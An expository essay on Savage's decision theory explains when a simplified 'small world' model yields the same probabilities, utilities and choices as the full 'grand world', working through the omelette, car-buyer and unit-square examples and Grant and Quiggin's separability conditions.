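# Can Utility over a Simplified World Model Agree with Preferences over the Real World?

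## Small worlds, the grand world and what agreement means

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what each option will lead to. Applying it requires a model of the choice, and the model leaves out most of the world. For example, a person deciding which car to buy does not model the weather of the next ten summers. Leonard Savage, the American statistician whose book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave the theory its best-known form, called such a model a small world. It groups many possibilities together and treats uncertain prospects as if they were settled outcomes. He contrasted it with the grand world, an idealised description that includes everything the agent cares about and everything that affects the results of its acts. Savage wanted to know when an agent's choices based on the small world match those it would make based on the grand world.

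The question also arises for artificial agents, because many of them plan with a learned world model, which predicts the results of actions, and their objectives may refer only to the coarse outcomes that the model can represent. If the model is too coarse, or if it later gains detail, the agent's choices may differ from those its designers would have wanted if they had considered everything relevant.

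### The omelette

*A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) describes Savage's system. It has a set of states, each a way the world might be, and a set of outcomes, which Savage called consequences. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state, and the agent has a preference ranking over acts.

Savage's own example is about making an omelette. Jeffrey (1977), in *Savage's Omelet*, quotes it at length and calls it the only example in the book, although the book also has the example of a car buyer, discussed below. Your wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you offer to finish the omelette. A sixth egg lies beside the bowl, and you must either use it or waste it. It may be good or rotten, so there are two states. You can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unopened. The outcomes below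 are Savage's. The numbers in brackets are invented utilities, which measure how much you value each outcome.

| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed (7) | five-egg omelette (8) |

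The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each weighted by the probability of the state that brings it about:

$$EU(f)=\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))$$

Here $f(s)$ is the outcome of act $f$ in state $s$, $p$ is probability and $u$ is utility. Suppose you think the egg is good with probability 0.8. Breaking it into the bowl then has an expected utility of 8, breaking it into a saucer 8.6 and throwing it away 7.2, so the saucer is the best choice. The bowl is best only when the probability of a good egg is above 7/8.

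Savage started instead from preferences among acts. He proved that if they satisfy seven postulates, there is one assignment of probabilities to events, and an assignment of utilities to outcomes, under which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The omelette example is too small for this theorem. It has only two states, and Gaifman and Liu point out that the agent's preferences then constrain the probabilities and utilities without fixing them. Savage's proof needs far more events. But because his theory derives the probability of an event from the agent's preferences, it makes sense to ask whether preferences in a small world yield the same probability as preferences in the grand world.

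### Look before you leap

Savage himself raised two problems with the omelette table, and *サヴェジ基礎論における術語worldについて(1)* (園, 1993), the start of a Japanese commentary by Shintarō Sono, reprints the passages in English. The first is that a husband who knows little about cooking may not be sure that one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, so "break into bowl" has no definite outcome when the egg is rotten. Savage's remedy is to split the states into four, combining whether the egg is good or rotten with whether a rotten egg spoils the omelette. The second problem is that one decision leads to another. If the omelette is ruined, somebody still has to find breakfast and placate the wife. Here Savage would split "break into bowl" into acts such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" and a version with a family trip to a neighbouring restaurant instead.

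Such repairs can change the choice. Suppose the restaurant breakfast, including your wife's anger, has a utility of 5. With the same probability of 0.8, breaking the egg into the bowl and going out if it is rotten then has an expected utility of 9, so the bowl is now better than the saucer, which has 8.6. Your opinion of the egg and your taste for omelettes haven't changed. The mistake in the first table was to give "no omelette" a utility of 0, which left out what you could do afterwards.

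Savage presents the two repairs as parallel, but 園 objects that they are not. Splitting the states leaves the list of acts unchanged, but adding acts usually introduces new uncertainties, such as whether there is any bread or when the restaurant opens. Each new act may therefore require splitting the states again, and it is hard to see where the process should stop.

Savage's examples of things a person might be uncertain about range from whether a particular egg is rotten to the entire past, present and future history of the universe. He held that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle, but he decided against using the universe for every problem because he thought that example was incurably vague and that modest worlds tailored to a problem are often a real simplification.

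Savage expressed the dilemma in two proverbs. "Look before you leap" is advice to consider every contingency in advance, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" is advice not to. Taken to its logical extreme, the first would require you to choose a policy for the rest of your life now, after examining every conceivable policy in minute detail against every possible state of the world. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is nothing like anything a human being can do, not because you might come to regret the policy. He thought that even planning a picnic or playing chess on this principle was beyond us.

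Savage nevertheless kept the "look before you leap" principle as the subject of his theory. He argued that crossing a bridge when you come to it means artificially confining your attention to a world small enough for you to apply the principle there. The theory therefore suits situations that the agent can survey in full, with every relevant state and act laid out beforehand. Savage admitted that he could state no criteria for picking such a situation out of a whole life. He thought it might be a matter of judgement and experience, and took some comfort from the fact that people do it constantly and largely agree about it in practice.

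Savage still used the impossible survey as a standard. *サヴェジ基礎論における術語Worldについて(9)* (園, 2000), a later part of the same commentary, reprints the section of the book where he returns to it. Under what he called an extreme idealisation, a person has only one decision to make in a lifetime, how to live, and might in principle make it once and for all. He added in a footnote that the idea would apply to anyone who became mature enough to choose a policy for the rest of their life, not to newborn babies. He conceded that the idea was highly unrealistic and proposed to use it "tongue in cheek". But he also wrote that any claim of his theory to realism rests on the idea that some of the everyday decisions into which people divide the grand decision reproduce its mechanism on a small scale.

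Savage relies heavily on the grand world but, as 園 observes, never formally defines it. He reuses the letter that had stood for the states of an egg, adding only "as always". One could write out a description of an egg but not of everything uncertain in a life, which is one source of later doubts about whether anyone has preferences over the grand world at all.

### Jones and the cars

Savage uses the example of Jones to argue that the grand world is needed. Jones has a thousand dollars. He can buy a particular sedan, buy a particular convertible, or keep the money and go without a car. On the usual analysis, Jones faces no uncertainty and only has to decide which of three sure enjoyments he likes best.

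These enjoyments are not actually certain, though, because what Jones gets from each option depends on events that the three-way comparison leaves out. The convertible is more fragile, and it makes up for this only if he manages to arrange the long holiday he hopes for in a warm and scenic part of the country. If he thought that he or someone in his family was about to fall ill and put him in financial trouble, he would buy neither car. If he feared severe inflation, he would be glad to turn his money into a car or almost any other durable goods.

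The usual analysis deals with this uncertainty by averaging over it. Suppose, for illustration, that the convertible is worth 12 to Jones if the holiday happens and 4 if it doesn't, while the sedan is worth 7 either way. If he thinks the holiday is 50% likely, the convertible has an expected utility of 8, and he should buy it. In the simple model, the convertible is just assigned 8 and the sedan 7. But Jones doesn't get 8 from the convertible in any state of the world. The 8 is an average over possibilities that the model leaves out, and it is correct only as long as Jones considers the holiday equally likely to happen or not.

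The same is true of nearly everything that people list as the result of a decision. Savage reserved the word "consequence" for a sure experience of the person deciding, and he came to think of it as an idealisation that perhaps nothing in practice ever approximates well. Ordinary decisions use coarse outcomes instead, and a coarse outcome is itself a gamble in the grand world. Even winning nothing in a lottery is a gamble in this sense, because the man who wins nothing may or may not fall ill, and the value to him of a day without a prize depends on that as well.

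### How a small world is made

Savage applies this lesson by constructing a small world in which Jones chooses among tickets in several lotteries. Whichever ticket he takes, he will get the sedan, the convertible, a thousand dollars or nothing. A state of this small world specifies which prize goes with each ticket. It leaves out illness and inflation, so a vast number of grand-world states correspond to each small-world state.

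Building a small world therefore begins with partitioning the grand-world states into groups, called cells, so that every state falls into exactly one cell. Each cell counts as a single state in the small world. The builder then chooses some grand-world acts to serve as outcomes, or prizes. For example, "get the convertible" has different results in different grand-world states, but in the small world it is a prize whose results are not broken down further. An act in the small world assigns one of these prizes to each cell.

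Every small-world act corresponds to exactly one act in the grand world. Each fully described state belongs to a cell, and the small-world act assigns a prize to that cell. The corresponding grand-world act yields whatever that prize brings Jones in that particular state. For example, if his ticket wins the convertible and the holiday falls through, he gets a fragile car but has no mountain roads to drive it on.

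Savage considered the objection that a cash prize is less like an act than an opportunity to choose among acts, since the winner can spend it on many different things. He thought this description was probably more accurate but saw little to gain from the complication, so he let the best act that a prize makes available stand for the prize. The ruined omelette needed the same treatment, because the table valued "no omelette" as having no breakfast when it should have used the value of the best remaining option for breakfast.

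### Three things that might agree

A small world can agree with the grand world in its ranking of acts, the utilities of its outcomes or the probabilities of its events. Savage reaches a different conclusion about each kind of agreement.

The small-world and grand-world rankings of acts agree by definition, because Savage stipulates that Jones prefers one small-world act to another exactly when he prefers the corresponding grand-world act. This agreement isn't guaranteed for a person who reasons inside a small model, because he can't take his preferences from the grand world. He assigns the utilities and probabilities himself and ranks the acts by the result. The husband with the omelette table did this, and at a probability of 0.8 he picked the saucer when the fuller model favoured the bowl.

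The result for utilities is stronger, and Savage found it somewhat surprising. If the small world satisfies his seven postulates, a prize's expected utility in the grand world can always serve as its utility in the small one. Jones can therefore assign the convertible a utility of 8 and treat it as a settled outcome.

Probabilities carry no such guarantee, as Jones's figures show. One ticket wins him the convertible if the holiday comes off, another wins it if the holiday falls through, and winning nothing has utility 0 in either case. The first ticket gives him an even chance of a prize worth 12 and the second an even chance of one worth 4, so their expected utilities are 6 and 2. An observer sees only the small world, where the convertible has a fixed utility of 8. To account for the 6 and the 2, the observer must conclude that Jones gives the holiday a probability of 3/4, though he gives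 it 1/2. The observer has the right ranking of the tickets and the right utility for the car, but the wrong probability, because the car is worth more to Jones if the holiday comes off, which is when the first ticket wins. Savage called a small world a microcosm if its probabilities and utilities both match those of the grand world, and a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies the postulates but its probabilities need not match.

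## Savage's test for a faithful small world

In the example of Jones's lottery tickets, an observer who saw only the small world concluded that Jones gave his holiday a probability of 3/4, although Jones gave it 1/2. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) worked out when this mistake arises. The small-world and grand-world rankings of acts agree by definition, so he only had to ask whether the probabilities and utilities that would explain an agent's small-world choices match those it has in the grand world.

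### From small-world acts to grand-world acts

Savage starts with an agent that satisfies his theory in the grand world, so it has a probability $P$ for every event and a utility for every outcome. He represents each outcome by its utility. A grand-world act is then a function $f$ that assigns a utility $f(s)$ to each fully described state $s$. The agent prefers the act with the higher expected value $E(f)$, calculated with $P$.

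A small-world act $a$ assigns a prize (a coarse outcome) to each cell, and Savage allows only finitely many prizes. In one of his lotteries, the ticket drawn determines whether the participant gets a car, gets a goat, faces a firing squad or gets nothing.

Write $\hat a$ for the grand-world act that corresponds to $a$, and $c(s)$ for the cell that contains the state $s$. The result of $\hat a$ in $s$ is whatever the prize for that cell is worth in $s$ itself:

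$$\hat a(s)=\big[a(c(s))\big](s)$$

Savage concedes that distinguishing $a$ from $\hat a$ may be pedantic, but the distinction matters for the expected value. If $k$ stands for a prize and "$a=k$" for the event that act $a$ delivers it, then

$$E(\hat a)=\sum_k P(a=k)\,E(k\mid a=k)$$

The last term is the prize's average worth over only the states in which this act delivers it. It can differ from $E(k)$, the prize's average worth over all states.

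Suppose a convertible is worth 3 more to a buyer than having no car if the summer is warm, and 1 more if it is cold. She gives a warm summer a probability of 0.4. Counting "no car" as 0, the convertible is worth $0.4\times3+0.6\times1=1.8$ to her on average. A ticket that wins the convertible only if the summer is warm is worth $0.4\times3=1.2$, because the car is worth 3 whenever the ticket wins. A ticket that wins it only if the summer is cold is worth $0.6\times1=0.6$. Neither ticket calculation uses the average of 1.8. She therefore prefers the ticket for a warm summer, even though she thinks a cold one is more likely.

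In a footnote, Savage remarks that a small world doesn't strictly need states. A collection of grand-world events would do, if it contains the complement of each of its members and the union of any two. He thinks this version is mathematically sounder, but grants that the version with cells shows more clearly how the small world repeats the structure of the grand one.

### Which postulates carry over

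A small world can yield its own probabilities and utilities only if it satisfies Savage's seven postulates. Savage assumes that the grand world satisfies them and checks whether the small world must then satisfy each one too.

| Postulate | What it requires | In a small world |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The agent can compare any two acts, and its ranking is transitive | Automatic |
| P2 | If two acts give the same results outside an event, their ranking depends only on their results within it | Automatic |
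| P3 | Learning that an event has occurred never changes the ranking of two outcomes, unless the agent treats the event as impossible | Can fail |
| P4 | Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize | Can fail |
| P5 | The agent prefers some outcome to another | Can fail |
| P6 | The agent can divide the states so finely that changing an act's outcome on any one piece leaves a given strict preference as it was | Can fail |
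| P7 | If the agent likes an act no better than any single outcome another act might give, it likes the first act no better than the second, and likewise with "no better" replaced by "no worse" | Automatic, according to Savage |

P1 and P2 carry over to the small world because each small-world act stands for a grand-world act, and the agent's ranking of grand-world acts already satisfies both postulates. Savage motivates P2 with a businessman who is considering buying a property and thinks the next presidential election is relevant. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he buys without knowing who will win. The same reasoning applies whether his states describe only the election or the whole history of the universe.

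P3 is more delicate, as Savage's own defence of it in the grand world shows. Someone going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both, and prefers the suit. If she learned that the picnic would not be near water, she would prefer the racket. This looks like a violation of P3, but Savage replies that owning a suit or a racket is an act, not an outcome. The real outcomes are experiences such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach fiddling with a new racket while the friends swim. He thinks that learning where the picnic is will not reverse the ranking of outcomes described this fully.

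But a small world treats such acts as outcomes, so the reversal returns. Suppose the picnic is by water with probability 0.6. The suit is worth 3 by water and 0 inland, while the racket is worth 0 by water and 3 inland. On average the suit is worth 1.8 and the racket 1.2, so she prefers the suit, but given that the picnic is inland, she prefers the racket. P3 therefore fails if the suit and racket are prizes in her small world and the picnic's location is among its events.

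Savage calls P7 automatic because the list of prizes is finite, but 園 correctly observes that this seems to presuppose P3. P7 also fails in this example if we add a sun hat worth 1 wherever the picnic is. She prefers both the suit and the racket to the hat, since each is worth more on average. P7 would therefore require her to like the hat no better than an act that gives her the racket by water and the suit inland. But she likes the hat better, because that act is worth 0 in both places and the hat is worth 1.

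Savage introduced P4 with an example about two eggs. A man takes a brown egg and a white egg from his icebox, and someone offers him a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good. The egg he picks is the one he thinks more likely to be good. Savage thought it would be unreasonable for him to switch eggs if the prize fell from a dollar to a penny. He allowed that a man might not bother to think carefully for a penny, and dealt with this by pretending that thinking takes no effort. Whatever happens, the man also gets two guaranteed good eggs in exchange for his own. His breakfast is then safe either way, which helps keep the value of the dollar from depending on the event he is betting on.

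The buyer of the convertible has no such protection. Suppose that her small world also includes a cash prize, worth 1 to her in either weather. A ticket that pays the cash if the summer is warm is worth 0.4 to her, and one that pays it if the summer is cold is worth 0.6. Playing for cash, she bets on cold. Playing for the car, she bets on warm. P4 fails, and no single probability can account for her choices, because the bets for the car would make a warm summer more likely than a cold one and the bets for cash would make it less likely. (With cash worth exactly 1, P3 fails as well, since in a cold summer she would be indifferent between the car and the cash, though she prefers the car overall. If the cash is worth 0.5, P3 holds again and P4 still fails.)

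P5 fails only if all the prizes are equally good, a case Savage thought too trivial to study. P6 fails in any small world with finitely many cells. If the only cells are "warm" and "cold", the buyer can't divide either of them into less probable pieces. Savage would have her choose a coin and include many tosses of it in the small world. Each combination of weather with a sequence of heads and tails is then a separate cell. She needn't think the coin is fair, but there must be enough tosses to make every sequence very unlikely. A finite number of tosses is enough for any one comparison, but closer comparisons need more. To satisfy P6 in full, the small world must have infinitely many cells.

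Savage found it encouraging that one could, without overwhelming difficulty, embed any small world in a somewhat larger one that satisfies the postulates. He referred readers back to the eggs and the coin. Adding the coin does fix the violation of P6. However, P3 and P4 apply to all the prizes and events in a small world, so adding more prizes or events can never remove a violation of P3 or P4. The buyer who bets on warm for the car and on cold for cash will do the same in any larger small world that still contains these four tickets. To satisfy P4, she would have to remove or replace a prize.

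### The probability that bets reveal

With the cash removed again, the only prizes are the convertible and no car. The convertible is better in both kinds of summer, so P3 holds, and Savage notes that P4 holds automatically when there are at most two prizes. To satisfy P6, we can give the buyer a spinner whose dial she can divide as finely as she likes and whose result has nothing to do with the weather or with what a car is worth to her. All seven postulates now hold, so her small world is a pseudo-microcosm. We still need to check whether it is also a microcosm.

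An observer can use the spinner to measure her probability for a warm summer. He offers her a choice between two tickets, one that wins the convertible if the summer is warm and one that wins it if the spinner stops within a marked sector, and he adjusts the sector until she doesn't care which she gets. The ticket for a warm summer is worth 1.2. The ticket for a sector covering a fraction $q$ of the dial is worth $1.8q$, because the spinner is unrelated to the weather and a car won on it is therefore worth its average of 1.8. She is indifferent when $q=2/3$. The observer records that she gives a warm summer a probability of 2/3, and all her choices in the small world will be consistent with that probability.

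Savage derives the general formula from bets of this kind. Let $g$ and $h$ be two prizes of which the agent prefers $h$; P5 guarantees that there are some. A bet on an event $B$ pays $h$ if $B$ occurs and $g$ if it doesn't. In the grand world its value is

$$E(g)+P(B)\,E(h-g\mid B)$$

The term $E(g)$ is the same whichever event the agent bets on. Of two events, it will therefore rather bet on the one with the larger value of $P(B)E(h-g\mid B)$, which is the probability of the event multiplied by the average advantage of $h$ over $g$ when the event occurs. Dividing by the overall advantage $E(h-g)$ makes the number equal to 1 for an event that is certain:

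$$Q(B)=\frac{P(B)\,E(h-g\mid B)}{E(h-g)}$$

For the convertible this gives $Q(\text{warm})=0.4\times3/1.8=2/3$, the same as the spinner did.

$Q$ behaves like a probability. Its values add up for events that can't occur together, and P3 ensures that they are never negative. In the picnic example, where P3 fails, the same formula applied to the suit and the racket gives "by water" a value of 3 and "inland" a value of −2, which can't be probabilities. If the postulates hold, Savage's theorem implies that only one probability ranks the events as the agent's bets do. $Q$ ranks them that way, so it is the one the observer will find.

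$Q$ can be very far from $P$. Suppose the convertible is worth no more in a cold summer than having no car. Then $Q(\text{cold})=0$, and the observer concludes that the buyer considers a cold summer impossible, although the buyer gives it a probability of 0.6. She behaves as if it were impossible because in a cold summer she doesn't care what she wins in this small world.

The choice of $g$ and $h$ was arbitrary, and yet there is only one $Q$. Every pair of prizes must therefore give the same answer. For any two prizes $f$ and $f'$ and any event $B$ of the small world,

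$$E(f-f'\mid B)\,P(B)=E(f-f')\,Q(B)$$

In a pseudo-microcosm, an event changes the average gap in worth between any two prizes by the same proportion. A warm summer multiplies the convertible's average advantage by 3/1.8, or 5/3, and the apparent probability of a warm summer is higher than the true one by the same factor, 2/3 instead of 0.4. If we add a cheaper car, worth half as much as the convertible in either weather, all the gaps still change by a factor of 5/3. The buyer bets on a warm summer whichever car is the prize, so P4 holds, and the observer still infers a probability of 2/3. The cash prize broke P4 because its advantage over nothing didn't change with the weather.

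P4 can therefore detect that prizes vary across events only if they vary differently from one another. An observer who keeps testing the buyer with cars of this kind will become increasingly confident of the wrong probability.

### Why the utilities match anyway

The same equation explains why the utilities always agree. Take any small-world act $a$ and write its value as the value of some fixed prize $g$ plus what the act adds to it. Then use the equation to replace $P$ with $Q$:

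$$E(\hat a)=E(g)+\sum_k E(k-g\mid a=k)\,P(a=k)$$

$$=E(g)+\sum_k E(k-g)\,Q(a=k)=\sum_k E(k)\,Q(a=k)$$

The two terms in $E(g)$ cancel in the last step because the $Q$ values of the events add up to 1. This leaves an ordinary expected utility, in which each prize's utility is its average worth in the grand world and each event's probability is its $Q$ value. It gives each act its exact grand-world value, and so ranks the acts correctly. The utilities need no correction because $Q$ already accounts for all the variation in what the prizes are worth.

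The convertible can thus have a fixed utility of 1.8, as long as the warm summer has a probability of 2/3. A problem arises when someone combines the utility from the small world with a probability from elsewhere. For example, the buyer might look up her actual probability of 0.4, perhaps from weather records, and multiply it by the car's average worth.

| Ticket for the convertible | Grand-world value | Using $Q$ and the average worth | Using $P$ and the average worth |
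|---|---|---|---|
| Wins if the summer is warm | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | 2/3 × 1.8 = 1.2 | 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72 |
| Wins if the summer is cold | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 1/3 × 1.8 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08 |

If she followed the last column, she would take the ticket for a cold summer, which is worth half as much to her as the other. Both numbers she used are correct in the grand world, where 0.4 is her probability for a warm summer and 1.8 is the convertible's average value to her. But she shouldn't multiply them, because the value of a ticket that wins only in a warm summer depends on what the convertible is worth to her in a warm summer.

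If $p$ is the probability of a warm summer, the warm ticket is better when $3p > 1-p$, which means $p > 1/4$. Someone who uses the average worth for both tickets will take the warm one only when $p > 1/2$, so she chooses wrongly only when $p$ is between 1/4 and 1/2. If she is deciding whether to buy the convertible outright, the average is the right value to use.

The observer can make the opposite mistake by using 2/3 where it doesn't apply. If he offers the buyer a cash prize, he will expect her to bet on a warm summer, but she will bet on a cold one. The 2/3 combines her opinion of the weather with the weather's effect on the value of convertibles, so it is reliable only for prizes whose value the weather affects in the same proportion.

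### When the probabilities match too

A pseudo-microcosm is a microcosm if $Q(B)=P(B)$ for every event in the small world. From the equation above, this happens exactly when

$$E(f-f'\mid B)=E(f-f')$$

for all coarse outcomes $f$ and $f'$ and every small-world event $B$ of positive probability. In other words, learning which small-world event has occurred must never change the average gap in worth between two prizes. The convertible fails the test, because its average advantage over no car is 1.8 overall, 3 given a warm summer and 1 given a cold one.

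The condition concerns the gaps in worth between prizes, so prizes may vary in worth as long as they vary together. For example, a warm summer could make the buyer's life better by 5 whether or not she had a car. A prize's worth may also be uncertain within an event. The condition would still hold if a convertible were worth exactly 1.8 more than no car in a cold summer and, with equal chances, either 0.8 or 2.8 more in a warm one, because the warm-summer average is also 1.8.

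Savage points out that the condition is nearly sufficient, even for a small world not already known to be a pseudo-microcosm. He says it implies all the postulates except P6 and makes $P$ agree with the agent's bets. Strictly, one must also assume P5, because a small world whose prizes are equally good in every event would meet the condition trivially. In a pseudo-microcosm, checking one pair of prizes that differ in average worth is enough. If the gap between them is the same in every event, $Q$ must equal $P$, and then the gap between any other two prizes is also the same in every event.

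A coarser small world can pass Savage's test where a finer one fails. Suppose the buyer leaves the weather out of her small world and keeps only the spinner. All her tickets then pay out according to where the spinner stops, and the convertible has its average worth of 1.8 in each of these events, so the small world is a microcosm. If she adds the weather to the events but still treats the convertible as a single prize, the small world is no longer a microcosm. Adding detail about the states therefore doesn't guarantee a better match if the prizes are described as crudely as before.

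She could instead split the prize into two outcomes, "a convertible in a warm summer" and "a convertible in a cold summer". But in Savage's system the agent must rank acts that give any outcome in any state, so she would need a preference about getting a warm-summer convertible in a cold summer. Gaifman and Liu stress that his proof needs constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state, and that many of these acts describe things that could not happen.

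Constant prizes, if there were any, would be worth the same in every grand-world state. One would then have a fixed advantage over another, so two that differed in worth would be enough to make $Q$ equal to $P$ in a pseudo-microcosm. The cash prize, worth 1 in either weather, comes close, and the buyer's bets for cash do reveal her true probability of 0.4. An observer can see that her bets for cash disagree with her bets for the car, but he can't tell from her choices that the cash has the steady value and the car the varying one. To know which bets to trust, he would have to know what each prize is worth to her in each kind of summer, which is information about the grand world.

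### Savage's unit square

Savage also gives a mathematical example of all this. The grand world is a unit square whose states are the points $(x,y)$, and the probability of a region is its area. The small world records only the horizontal position $x$, so each cell is a vertical line from the bottom of the square to the top. One prize is worth 0 in every state. The value of every other prize is a multiple of a fixed positive function $h(x,y)$.

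All the gaps between prizes are then multiples of $h$ as well, so they all vary in the same proportion and the postulates hold, however many multiples are on the list. The probability that the agent's bets reveal has a density over $x$,

$$q(x)=\frac{\int_0^1 h(x,y)\,dy}{\int_0^1\!\int_0^1 h(x,y)\,dx\,dy}$$

which is the average worth of $h$ along the vertical line at $x$, divided by its average worth over the whole square. The small world is a microcosm only if $q(x)=1$ for essentially every $x$, and Savage remarks that this is not at all typical.

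Take $h=\tfrac12+x$, for example, so that the prize is worth more the further to the right the state lies. The average of $h$ over the square is 1, and therefore $q(x)=\tfrac12+x$. For the left half of the square,

$$Q(\text{left half})=\int_0^{1/2}\left(\tfrac12+x\right)dx=\tfrac14+\tfrac18=0.375$$

The right half has an area of 0.5, so its true probability is 0.5. An agent that considers the two halves equally likely will prefer to bet on the right half because the prize is worth more there. An observer will conclude that the agent believes the right half is more probable.

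If the worth of the prize depends on height instead, with $h=\tfrac12+y$, it still varies from ½ to 1½, but all the variation is within the cells. Each vertical line has the same average, so $q(x)$ equals 1 everywhere and the left half gets its correct probability of 0.5. A model can therefore safely leave out something that strongly affects the value of its prizes, provided the effect has the same average in every cell.

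Savage's theory assigns a probability to every subset of the square, including very irregular ones, and requires only that probabilities add up over finitely many events. Under such a probability, integrating over $y$ first and then over $x$ is not guaranteed to give the double integral, so one has to choose $h$ with some care. The two functions used here are smooth enough to avoid this problem.

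### The lottery drum

Savage thought that one could confidently assume a match in some cases, even though the unit square suggests that mismatches should be common. His example is a lottery in which someone draws numbered tickets from a drum. For an ordinary person, the numbers drawn affect his life only through the rules of the lottery. A car or a thousand dollars is worth the same to him whichever numbers come up, unless he, or perhaps a person or organisation he deals with, holds tickets. More precisely, the events describing the draw are statistically independent of the grand-world acts that serve as prizes. This implies the matching condition, because the agent then learns nothing about what any prize is worth from the result of the draw.

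Independence is stronger than the condition itself, which concerns only average gaps. It also concerns $P$, the probability in the grand world, so it can't be inferred directly from choices in the small one. Savage said a simple description of independence in terms of a person's own qualitative judgements would be desirable, but he didn't have one. Even for the lottery, where he felt sure of the match, he admitted that he couldn't formally analyze what made him sure.

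Savage still felt that there was only a remote possibility of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a real microcosm. This seems right for drums, dice and spinners, since people build them so that their results are unrelated to anything else. There is also some reason to believe it when the prizes are varied. A small world with varied prizes can satisfy the postulates and still mislead only if the gaps in value between all the prizes vary in the same proportion from event to event, which would be a coincidence if the prizes included cash, cars and holidays. Normally P4 would fail first, which would reveal the problem. But with only one prize, as in the convertible example, no coincidence is needed. The prize only has to be worth more in some of the events that deliver it than in others, as an umbrella is worth more when it rains.

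A person can test the seven postulates in a small world without detailed knowledge of the grand one, but Savage thought it impossible to verify the matching condition "without taking the grand world much too seriously". He took some consolation in constant prizes until, after a conversation with Francesco Brambilla, he reluctantly accepted that using the idea of a constant prize also meant taking the grand world seriously. He had found no practical criterion, and he called this difficulty "to say the least, ground for caution".

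## When other risks and decisions can be left out

Savage's test concerns events and prizes within the small world. A small world also omits other risks the agent bears and other decisions it has to make. Someone considering a bet, for example, rarely thinks about what her house will be worth next year or which pension she will choose. In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) ask when such omissions are harmless. They look for agreement in the best act, meaning that the best choice in the small world is also part of the best overall plan in the grand world.

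### Two conditions

Grant and Quiggin describe the world with a list of propositions, each true or false. Nature determines some of them, such as whether a force-five hurricane hits Galveston, and the agent determines the rest, such as whether she buys flood insurance for her house in Houston. She is aware of only some propositions of each kind, and these make up her small world. She gives the events in it the same probabilities she would if she were aware of every proposition.

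The first condition is multiplicatively separable utility. The overall outcome must split into two parts, one that depends only on the choices and events she considers and one that depends only on those she doesn't. If $u_r$ is the utility of the part she considers and $u_u$ the utility of the rest, her overall utility must be

$$u=u_r+u_u+k\,u_r u_u$$

for some constant $k$, with $1+ku_r$ and $1+ku_u$ always positive. If $k$ is zero, the two utilities simply add up. If $k$ is positive, doing well in one part makes an improvement in the other worth more to her, and if $k$ is negative, it makes the improvement worth less.

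The second condition is that the events she considers are statistically independent of those she doesn't.

To see why these conditions are enough, let $a$ stand for the choices she considers and $b$ for her other choices. If $k=0$, her expected utility is

$$E[u(a,b)]=E[u_r(a)]+E[u_u(b)]$$

Her choice of $a$ affects only the first term, so the $a$ that is best in the small world is also best in the grand world, whatever $b$ is. Here the result holds without the second condition, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the two terms are correlated.

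If $k>0$, multiplying the formula for $u$ by $k$ and adding 1 turns it into a product:

$$1+ku=(1+ku_r)(1+ku_u)$$

The expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values. With the second condition, therefore,

$$1+kE[u(a,b)]=\big(1+kE[u_r(a)]\big)\big(1+kE[u_u(b)]\big)$$

Both factors on the right are positive. If $k>0$, higher utility means a larger product, so whatever $b$ is, she does best by choosing the $a$ with the highest $E[u_r(a)]$, as she does in the small world. If $k<0$, higher utility means a smaller product, but a higher $E[u_r(a)]$ also makes the first factor smaller, so the same $a$ is best.

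Grant and Quiggin's main example is an agent with constant absolute risk aversion, whose willingness to take a bet doesn't depend on how much money she already has. Her utility for an amount of money $c$ is $1-e^{-\alpha c}$, where a larger $\alpha$ means she is more risk-averse. If her total money is the sum of the amounts $c_r$ and $c_u$ from the two parts, then $e^{-\alpha(c_r+c_u)}=e^{-\alpha c_r}e^{-\alpha c_u}$, so the first condition holds with $k=-1$ and she can ignore any independent risk to her money.

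The result extends to an agent who discovers new propositions over time and doesn't forget the old ones. Grant and Quiggin apply the two conditions to each discovery. Utility must separate into the part she already considered and the new part, with a $k$ that may differ from one discovery to the next, and the new events must be independent of the old. If she then reviews her earlier choices with her greater awareness, but without using information that arrived after she made them, she will still find them optimal, which Grant and Quiggin call sequential consistency. Suppose the woman in Houston has constant absolute risk aversion and has already decided about flood insurance. She can leave that decision alone if she discovers an investment unrelated to floods, but she has to reconsider it if she discovers that she could raise her house above the flood level, because raising the house changes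 what the insurance is worth.

### When the conditions fail

Logarithmic utility violates the first condition if the amounts of money are added together. Suppose an agent has a wealth of 10 and her utility is the natural logarithm of her final wealth. Someone offers her a bet with an even chance of gaining 8 or losing 4. If she accepts, her average utility is $(\ln 18+\ln 6)/2=2.34$. If she refuses, it is $\ln 10=2.30$, so she accepts.

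But suppose she has ignored another risk, independent of the bet, that will make her wealth 15 or 5 with equal chances. With the bet, she will end up with 23, 13, 11 or 1, and her average utility is 2.02. Without it, she will have 15 or 5, and her average utility is 2.16, so she should refuse the bet. The ignored risk leaves her average wealth at 10, but losing 4 lowers her utility far more when she has 5 than when she has 10.

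Whether utility is separable also depends on how the outcomes combine. Suppose the bet multiplies her wealth by 1.8 or 0.6 instead. At a wealth of 10, this is the same bet as before. But the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so now $k=0$. The bet adds $(\ln 1.8+\ln 0.6)/2\approx0.04$ to her expected utility whatever her wealth turns out to be, so she can accept it without considering any other risk to her wealth, even a correlated one.

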